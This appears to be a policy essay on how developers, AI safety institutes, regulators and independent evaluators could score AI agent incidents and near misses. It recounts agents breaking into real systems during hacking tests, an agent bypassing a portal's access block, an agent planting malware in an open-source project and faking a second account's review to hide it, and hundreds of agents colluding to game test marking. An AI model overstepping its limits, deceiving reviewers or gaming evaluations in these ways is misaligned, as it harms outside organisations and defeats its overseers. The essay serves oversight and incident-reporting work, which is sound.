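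Outside scorers can run into the same problem when they use a model as a rater. METR used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to place each of its 44 agent incidents within its tier, and seven of those incidents came from the Opus 4.7 system card. METR could easily have cross-checked the grades with a different company's model, though the overlap does not show that they were too lenient.

### Two disclosures in 2026

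The record of what developers disclosed that summer is a better test than their written procedures. These are the main dates for the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July and for the OpenAI agent that got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme:

| | Anthropic's three incidents | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | From April | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
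| When the developer found it | 23–24 July | By 11 August |
| How | A review of 141,006 past test runs | A review of "billions" of test and training runs |
| When it contacted those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
| Who told the public | Anthropic, on 30 July | Australia's prime minister, in late September |
| Severity grade | None | "Low" impact, from the Australian agency |

Both companies missed these events at the time and found them by searching old records after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic acknowledges that it and the contractor that supplied the tests could have reviewed records more thoroughly and watched the runs as they happened. A count made in spring 2026 would therefore have been lower than one made in August, only because nobody had searched yet.

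#### What Anthropic's account lets a reader judge

Each of the three incidents involved a different Claude model. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with the contractor, they were connected to the internet. While trying to complete a hacking exercise, each model gained access to a real organisation's systems.

The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that the target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the same company in four runs, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not, and its malicious code ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real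 and stopped, although it had already got in.

Anthropic gave none of these incidents a severity grade, but it called the Opus 4.7 incident the "most serious impact" it had found, ranking it by outcome. A scorer who cared about how close each incident came to a worse outcome might put Mythos 5 first. Its code reached organisations it had not chosen and did not know about, and an outside website's automatic security check removed the code after about an hour. The research model's attack ended because the model decided to stop. A scale written beforehand would have had to specify whether such a decision counts as a safeguard, and how reliable a safeguard it is.

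Anthropic also considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and setup around a model. That verdict is convenient for a company that sells the models. The false instructions support it, but the four Opus 4.7 runs count against it. Anthropic published both sets of facts, so readers can use its own evidence to dispute the verdict, which makes the account more useful than a grade alone.

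Readers could not check everything, because Anthropic promised to release only one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others for the time being to protect the organisations affected. It was also discussing an outside review with METR that would include all the transcripts and some access to the models. Anthropic later added a fourth incident to the July total.

#### Why Australia waited 84 days

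The OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. When the Medicare portal blocked its access to some information, it got in anyway and reached non-public information, including internal file names and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's message to the Australian government. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. The size of OpenAI's review partly excuses the first delay. OpenAI attributes the second to "validating and investigating the facts", which is harder to accept when Anthropic contacted the organisations it had affected within three days of identifying its incidents. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and followed it with the details.

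The message went to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took almost 36 hours to notice it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 15 September the agency's security staff confirmed the weakness in the portal, rated the incident's impact "low" and took the portal offline.

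The "low" grade therefore came from outside the AI developer, but not from a disinterested party. Services Australia was responsible for the portal, which Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes as a dated legacy system, and had missed the intrusion for nearly three months. Staff were also still investigating when the grade was given. The grade may well be right about the harm, which the deputy prime minister later called "relatively minor", but it doesn't measure how close the event came to something worse. The agent kept going after a refusal, and it might have done the same at a portal that did hold patients' records.

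Services Australia staff used the agency's own server logs, which OpenAI did not have, to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. When an agent accesses someone else's systems, the victim's logs provide a second record that the developer does not control. No such record exists for an event that stays inside a developer's own network.

The government, like the developer, had a reason to keep quiet. A Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Governments may therefore also delay telling the public, which is a reason to record separately when a developer found an event, when it told those affected and when the public heard.

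### OpenAI's new deadlines

OpenAI's September framework should shorten some of these delays. Under it, OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admits its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because the company tended to save up several cases for one report.

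The six cases OpenAI published with the framework show how long it could take to disclose an event. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered each one. At least two were discovered on 25 May, 114 days before publication, and the most recent was discovered 38 days before. In one of the May cases, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. This seems to be the event that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025, in which case OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and almost four more to publish it.

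Under the 12-day target, the May cases would have been published by mid-June. The target would not have covered the Medicare incident, because complex cases, including many that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable. According to Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, OpenAI says its security and legal obligations come first when an event has affected a third party. That is reasonable when early publication would help other attackers. But the simplest cases still have the firmest deadlines, whereas EU rules set the shortest deadlines for the worst incidents, as Fortune (2026) reports.

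The six reports are not a sound basis for estimating how often OpenAI's models misbehave. OpenAI warns against using them this way and says they do not cover every known case or the full range of severity. An outsider can learn from each report but cannot tell whether the unpublished cases are mostly milder or more serious.

OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. This would help, because its own staff currently decide both what happened and whether the public should know. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

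### Making a first score checkable

A developer's first score can be useful even if it is biased, as long as someone else can find the bias. That takes preparation before the event, starting with the scale, because a developer that writes the scale afterwards can choose one on which its own event looks mild. OpenAI promised criteria for cases like the wiki only after outsiders had exposed the wiki. A developer should publish its scale with a date and a version number. When it changes the scale, it should score a few old events on both versions so that readers can see whether the change made its record look better.

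The rules must also define what counts as one event. Anthropic's July account covers six runs, three incidents and one underlying misunderstanding about internet access. By switching between these counts, a developer could report one event in a bad year and six in a good one without stating anything false. OpenAI similarly treated 27 altered summaries as one case. The simplest solution is for developers to report events at every level, so that outsiders can regroup them.

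A deadline works only if the developer cannot move its starting point. If it runs from when a company has "validated" an event, the company can take as long as it likes to validate without missing the deadline. It would be better to count from when an employee or a monitor first flags the event, and to require a provisional score within days. The developer could revise that score as it learned more, but it should keep the original. If scores repeatedly started high and fell before publication, the pattern would be worth an outsider's attention, even if each revision had a good explanation.

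Anthropic's account contains much of what written reasons for a score would need. It lists the missing precautions and describes what each model did. Anthropic also claims that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. A scorer who accepted this claim could score the incidents as less severe, so the developer should say whether it has tested such a claim or only assumes it. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the test.

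Preserved logs matter most for the events that a developer says did not happen. Anthropic reported no break-in in exactly 141,000 of the runs it reviewed. If an outsider re-read 3,000 of those at random and found no break-ins, a standard rule of thumb would let them be 95% confident that Anthropic had missed fewer than about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. Across all 141,000 runs, Anthropic could still have missed up to about 141 break-ins, many more than it reported.

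Random checks are therefore a weak way to look for rare events. The outsider would do better to search for runs in which a model contacted an outside address, which is possible only if the developer has kept its network records as well as the transcripts. The outsider could also add a few realistic fake break-ins to the records and see whether the developer's reviewers catch them. The developer should also keep a copy of the model for each event that gets a score, because nobody can repeat the run without it.

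Staff who disagree with a score are the easiest check on it, since they already have access to the evidence. In one policy, OpenAI asks employees to raise concerns about AI safety and promises to protect good-faith debate. It also asks anyone who disagrees with an outcome to consider whether the decision was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated, in which case "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is decent advice for most workplace decisions, but disagreement about a precursor score is informative because it shows how much the score depends on who chose it.

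The UK Airprox Board prints its members' opposing views for this reason. A developer could have two or three employees score each event separately before discussing it, and keep their scores alongside the final one. An employee who still thinks the final score is too low should be able to send their reasons to an outside checker without asking a manager. Otherwise, the employees best placed to notice a lenient score would need permission from the managers who have the most to lose from a higher one.

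## Can AI safety institutes or regulators score AI events?

A government scorer has no model to sell, so it should find it easier than a developer would to publish a high score. But it can score only the events it hears about, and it needs staff who can tell how close an event came to disaster. Most government bodies that deal with frontier AI are strong at either finding out about events or judging them, and weak at the other.

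AI safety institutes can test a model but cannot make a developer report anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both work by agreement with developers. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has legal powers over them, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives compulsory reports of the worst incidents. New York is giving a similar role to an office in its Department of Financial Services, under a law called the RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2026 the five compared like this:

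| Body | What it may demand | What it receives | Who decides that an event is reportable | Do near misses count? | Must it grade or publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Nothing | What developers agree to share, plus its own test results | Nobody, because there is no duty to report | Only if someone chooses to share them | No |
| CAISI (US) | Nothing | The same | Nobody | The same | No |
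| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models and corrective measures | Reports of serious incidents | The developer, using the legal definition | Only as part of other reports | No |
| California | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of some risk assessments | Both of these, plus reports from the public | The developer | Only some cases of deception | A yearly anonymous summary from 2027, without grades |
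| New York | Reports of critical safety incidents, from January 2027 | No compulsory reports yet | The developer | Much as in California | A yearly report, without grades |

None of the five has to score an event. An institute could choose to, but a developer that disliked the score could give it less access next time. Even if that never happened, the institute's staff would know that it could.

### What the laws make developers report

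The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared the main laws as they stood in April 2026. The EU definition excludes near misses, because an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches laws that protect fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment.

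The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds reporting deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. It also asks developers to consider near misses when they reassess risks or report a serious incident but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, it has no separate channel for reporting them. An AI Office official might therefore learn that ten agents had escaped without doing damage only from the background to a report on an eleventh that did.

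Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to fix a problem or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model, so the office does not depend entirely on developers to report one.

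California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers fewer kinds of harm. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

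SB 53 requires developers to report one type of incident even if it causes no harm. They must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The rule excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. This is the closest that either the EU or the Californian law comes to mandatory near-miss reporting, but it doesn't cover deception of anyone other than the developer.

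New York's act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. The legislature originally passed a broader definition of a reportable incident, but amendments brought it close to California's, so the main difference will be the deadline.

Under all three laws, the developer first judges whether its own event qualifies. An authority can punish a developer for judging wrongly, but only if it finds out about the event. OpenAI's agent in the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody and, as far as OpenAI could tell, read no patients' records. If the same thing had happened to a portal in California or the EU, OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report it under these laws.

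International health rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, without first assessing how serious the outbreak is. An AI law could similarly list events that a developer must always report, such as an agent leaving its test environment and reaching someone else's computer. The developer would still have to notice the event, but it could no longer decide that the event was too minor to report.

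### A test of the rules for escalating incidents

Gomez and colleagues also designed their own rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. A scorer applies eight criteria and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

The first two criteria require that AI helped to cause the incident and that no exclusion, such as one for military systems, applies. The third sends three kinds of event straight to "escalate" before anyone has confirmed harm: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a developer's loss of control over a system. The fourth groups incidents that share a cause.

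The scorer then rates the harm on a five-level scale, which the team took from an existing database of AI incidents:

| Level | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Little or no noticeable effect |
| 2. Minor | Limited and easy to put right |
| 3. Substantial | Significant enough to need intervention |
| 4. Severe | Serious and possibly lasting |
| 5. Catastrophic | Widespread and possibly irreversible, such as deaths or the failure of major infrastructure |

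The scorer rates each type of harm separately, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. An incident reaches the threshold if any one type scores 4 or 5. Several 3s are not enough, because the scale has no way to combine them. Such an incident may still go to "escalate" under the next two criteria, which cover harm that spreads across borders or has permanent effects abroad.

#### Near misses come last

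The scale measures harm that happened, so near misses score low on it and have a separate criterion at the end. The scorer marks a near miss as "alert" if the averted incident would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers' systems or systems in other countries. Otherwise the scorer discards the event, though a national authority might still want to follow it up.

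The team tried the rules on ten real incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". In one of the two "alert" incidents, security researchers got into the database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, and could control agents that had permission to spend money. The actual harm was level 2 or 3 because the researchers reported the security hole and the platform closed it within hours. Criminals could have caused harm at level 4 or 5.

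The near-miss criterion worked well here, but it doesn't measure how close an event came to causing harm. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that harm prevented by a working safeguard differs from harm avoided by chance, and that their rules do not yet distinguish the two, so either case could be classified as an "alert". This is reasonable for deciding whom to warn, which is the rules' purpose, but a precursor score needs the distinction.

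Because the same team wrote and applied the rules, the test cannot show whether two officials would reach the same result, only where the rules lack the information or definitions they need.

#### Gaps for loss of control

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a research summary by Gomez and Machado, describes loss of control as one of the most weakly defined areas. The EU code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California also requires a death or injury. The study's own rules apply when the developer lacks a "confirmed ability" to intervene, correct or shut down the system.

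That wording doesn't require a death, but it is hard to apply to an agent that nobody is watching. A developer may take two months to notice a problem, even if it can then stop the agent in seconds. Scorers could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had control during those two months. The rules would need a time limit to settle this. For example, they could treat a system as out of control if it acted outside its permitted limits for an hour without anyone detecting it.

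Developers also hold most of the evidence. The study found gaps in access to interaction logs, internal safety assessments and records of earlier warnings for nearly all the incidents it tested. Gomez and colleagues doubt that developers would share this material with an incident registry unless the law required it.

Grouping incidents might help with repeated escapes, but the rules allow only about 30 days between incidents with a shared technical cause, and about 90 days when different models behave in the same way. OpenAI took longer than 30 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, so the shorter window could have closed before anyone knew there was an incident to group. The rules also add up the harm of grouped incidents, so twenty harmless escapes would total zero, even if they made a disaster look much more likely.

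### The UK institute's own incident

In July 2026, AISI had an incident of its own during a hacking exercise that tested seven models on two simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI designed the exercise, detected the problem and wrote the public account, so it carried out most of the tasks that surround scoring an event by itself.

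AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests, so it could measure what the models could do without them. The agents used their internet access against people who had nothing to do with the test. They did not break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent chose one target because the project's name matched a keyword in the exercise, and another because a developer's email domain matched an address in the agent's records. The agent wrongly concluded that the simulated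 network would install an update from the project, which would let it take over a machine there.

The agent proposed a change that contained a real bug fix and hidden malware. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its independent check. The agent went through three versions of the malware before the project's maintainer closed the proposal.

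#### Counting the actions

AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from a single line of activity by one agent. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The Hacker News cautions against treating these counts as rates, because AISI had not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

AISI reports that nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of 35 runs (3%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so one agent's behaviour may have raised the count for others.

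AISI assessed each event for its potential to cause harm, and its public report describes the four most significant behaviours without grading them. Under the study's escalation rules, the attack on the open-source project would probably not have triggered immediate escalation, because AISI could stop the agent once it noticed the attack. The attack did almost no actual harm, so the result would depend on how much damage the malware could have done if the maintainer had accepted it. It would have infected the computers of the project's developers and of anyone who later downloaded its installers. A scorer who rated that potential harm level 4 would issue an alert, and one who rated it level 3 would discard the event.

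#### What AISI did well and badly

AISI responded quickly once it knew about the incident. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It then reviewed every run, notified GitHub, and helped remove what the agents had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

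But AISI was slow to notice. The most serious attack had been going on for more than a day before the alarm, and a stranger on GitHub probably spotted it first. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs it had misconfigured the instructions, so the exercise appeared to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules.

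AISI made all these admissions itself, which counts in its favour. It gained little by publishing that its own mistakes had made the task harder, or that "the margin between failure and success was narrow" in several cases. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* argues that the accusations of exaggeration made against developers are harder to make against a government body. That seems right for exaggeration meant to increase sales, since AISI has no model to promote.

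AISI still had a stake in how the incident was described. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists it as the deployer of the agents, much like an airline reporting on its own flight. AISI could protect its reputation with a mild account or help justify its budget with a dramatic one. Its report does some of both, describing AISI as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and the behaviour as "precisely the kind" that AISI exists to uncover. An outside scorer would probably have left out both remarks. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

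#### Did the agent think the people were real?

A scorer might treat the attack as less alarming if the agent believed that its targets were part of the simulation. In some of its written reasoning, quoted by iTnews, the agent accepted that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it apparently concluded that the developers it was attacking were part of the simulation.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the test in simulation. They found that the model frequently decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

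This is good evidence that a scorer should not lower a score just because the agent wrote that nobody was real. It also shows that a government institute can do repeat testing that otherwise only a developer could do. But the conclusion suits AISI, because it puts more of the responsibility on the model and less on the test. Anthropic, by contrast, blamed its own three incidents mainly on the set-up. Both may be right, since the incidents were different, but each organisation stressed the explanation that was more favourable to itself.

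AISI could rerun the attack only because it had access to the model. Developers may now attach more conditions to that access. After the AISI incident and another at an outside tester, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. CyberScoop reports that the review will cover testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. These precautions are sensible, but they also give developers more control over tests that might lead a government to discover an event.

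### Comparison with the nuclear regulator

The NRC can score precursors because licensees must report failures even when nobody is hurt. EU and state AI laws require reports mainly after harm has occurred, and AISI and CAISI cannot require them. No AI authority has inspectors permanently stationed at a developer, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. The EU AI Office could request the records of a near miss, but usually only if it already knew the near miss had happened.

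The NRC also has its own risk model of each plant. Nobody has an equivalent for an AI agent. AISI's simulated copies of its test are a start, since they can show how often a model attacks under given conditions, but they don't show how often a maintainer would accept the code or how far the malware would then spread. A government scorer would have to estimate both, as a developer would.

AISI compares fairly well on specialist staff. Its researchers can run frontier models, analyse their reasoning and reconstruct an attack, although the July runs suggest that it needed better engineers for its safeguards. California's emergency office mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. New York's Department of Financial Services mainly supervises banks and insurers, but it has taken their 72-hour cyber incident reports for years. That experience would help it handle deadlines and incomplete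 reports, but would help less with judging whether a model's decision to stop counts as a safeguard.

Most of these bodies are weak on one point, which is that they aren't clearly separate from efforts to promote the AI industry. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Congress split it up, and the NRC took over regulation. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. CAISI is in the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. The EU AI Act is meant to "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI as well as to protect people from AI's harms. California's emergency office has no role in promoting AI, but the state collects a lot of tax from the companies that report to the office.

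### Political pressure, and what legal power can replace

Governments have already changed what the institutes are for. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and on the same day announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. That June the US Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, now CAISI, and gave it the additional job of guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Those governments could use a high score for an American developer's near miss as evidence for such regulation.

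None of this shows that a minister has ever asked an institute to soften a finding, and AISI did publish an embarrassing report about two of the world's leading developers and itself. But that report gave a description rather than scores, and a minister might take more interest in a yearly table of scores that made one company look worse than its rivals.

A regulator set up by law has more protection, because abolishing its duties usually takes new legislation, but that protection is incomplete. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A small state office with a handful of AI specialists would struggle to defend an unpopular score while its own law was being challenged.

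Legal power may make up for thin expertise. An authority does not need to understand every log if it can make the developer hand over the logs, explain them and answer follow-up questions under threat of a fine. It can also hire people who understand them, as the EU AI Office is allowed to do when it evaluates a model. By contrast, AISI's researchers, however skilled, could not have demanded the records of the Medicare intrusion.

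This argument is strong on missing information but weaker on judgement, because someone still has to know which question to ask. Gujarat's pollution board could close a factory but had no reliable readings to act on, whereas the FAA had the radar data for its helicopter route but did not look for the pattern. A developer could answer every question truthfully and still keep a low score if the official did not think to ask whether the last safeguard had ever been tested.

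An authority could collect the records and an institute could score them, which would combine their strengths. The authority would set the penalties, so the institute would not need its scores to justify fines. Europe is closest to this arrangement because the AI Office can already demand access and appoint experts. Britain has an institute but no law that compels reports. In the United States, the compulsory reports go to the states, while CAISI is part of the federal government, which has told its lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

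## Can independent auditors or evaluators score AI events?

Independent auditors and evaluators have some of the expertise that regulators lack. Non-profits such as METR employ people who study how frontier models behave, and they don't sell models or report to a minister. But developers can refuse them access, so they usually work under conditions the developer sets. Probably the fullest example so far of an outside examination is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let outsiders study how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face.

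### Six days at OpenAI

The attack happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Agents that should have been isolated from each other and from the internet broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents, and it announced this the next day.

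OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked as a contractor for METR. They describe the arrangement in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The plan was to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

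The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They told OpenAI that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

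METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the investigators could run the models to ten times its original level. Three people could not have read the transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

#### Seven questions

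The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was reasonable, and the answer was yes. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But this answer also suits OpenAI, because it moves some of the blame from the model to the test.

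The agreement left out several questions that matter more for a precursor score:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had gone
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training

Scorers need the first to judge how close the event came to a serious accident, and the third to judge how bad that accident could have been. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did without having the evidence to score the event.

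The investigation also covered a narrow period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May, or the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

#### What OpenAI could change

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR and Redwood's report except the general scope and terms of their work. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. It also commented on drafts, and METR and Redwood changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

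In return, the investigators could state at the front of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not disclosed in the text, and they state that it had not. This is a useful protection against secret cuts, but it cannot show readers how the emphasis changed.

METR depends on good relationships with developers, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say, with unusual frankness, that these concerns affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, but that they stand by their conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem with paying clients, though METR risked losing access rather than fees.

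### Gaps in the evidence

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators could not use this model, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could rerun the event to see how often the agents would attack.

The investigators found a good way to check whether they had most of the transcripts. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 100 random messages from the board. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check would have missed any agent absent from both. Some of the records were also unreliable.

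Much of the reading was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had also powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, it replied that its first review may have been too harsh. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

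A precursor score based on such summaries could be too low without anyone intending it. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. A model from a different company might have caught some of the errors, and so might a second group of people reading only a few dozen transcripts.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August:

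| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Main period | 7 to 13 July | April to late July |
| Main subject | How the agents behaved and reasoned | The break-in, OpenAI's response and its plans |
| Outside influence | OpenAI commented on drafts and could remove information | The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings |
| Severity grade | None | None |

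The investigators mainly helped by explaining the scale and motive of the attack. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their explanation that the agents could already produce the test answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. News accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI's own report has less on the motive and describes the agents as looking for material and solutions relevant to their tasks.

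The agents' motive matters to a scorer because it affects which safeguards would have helped. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by keeping the answers off the internet, but that would have done little to stop agents that were trying to deceive the marker.

The investigators also produced something close to a failure rate. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. A scorer could reasonably conclude that the model's restraint was a very weak safeguard in these conditions. But the agents influenced one another, so the result is closer to a single observation than to 533 separate trials.

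#### The warnings in OpenAI's report

OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack is unflattering to the company. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and gaining internet access they should not have had. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The activity that led to the attack began the next day.

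These were themselves precursor events, and the staff who let the test continue on 27 June had in effect given one of them a low score. Their decision probably seemed reasonable at the time. OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI also concedes some early signals could have led to a faster response.

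OpenAI claims the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the same event is now much less likely to happen again. However, OpenAI is quoted in the online discussion of the investigators' report as saying it tuned its monitors using what it learned from the attack. A monitor should do well on the event its designers studied, so OpenAI's claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would catch the next event. The investigators could not test the claim because OpenAI's fixes were outside their scope.

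The two reports do not count as a first score and a blind second score. OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own report. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had explained the event to them and commented on their drafts.

#### What a score would have needed

Neither report appears to contain a grade for the event, and none of the seven questions called for one. OpenAI was still developing severity levels for deciding when staff should escalate misbehaviour.

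A scorer would have wanted to know what stopped the attack. Around the start of 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators that METR had identified, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. If OpenAI had a control that ended the runs, a safeguard worked. But the runs may have happened to reach a time limit, in which case OpenAI was lucky and the attack came closer to being much worse. An official using the European aviation scale could give quite different scores in these two cases.

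The score would also depend on what the agents might have done with more time or a different target. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital. The investigators found at least one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part, but they had agreed not to examine whether the others would have gone further. Without access to the model, which is locked away, a scorer could do little better than guess.

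### Objections to the terms

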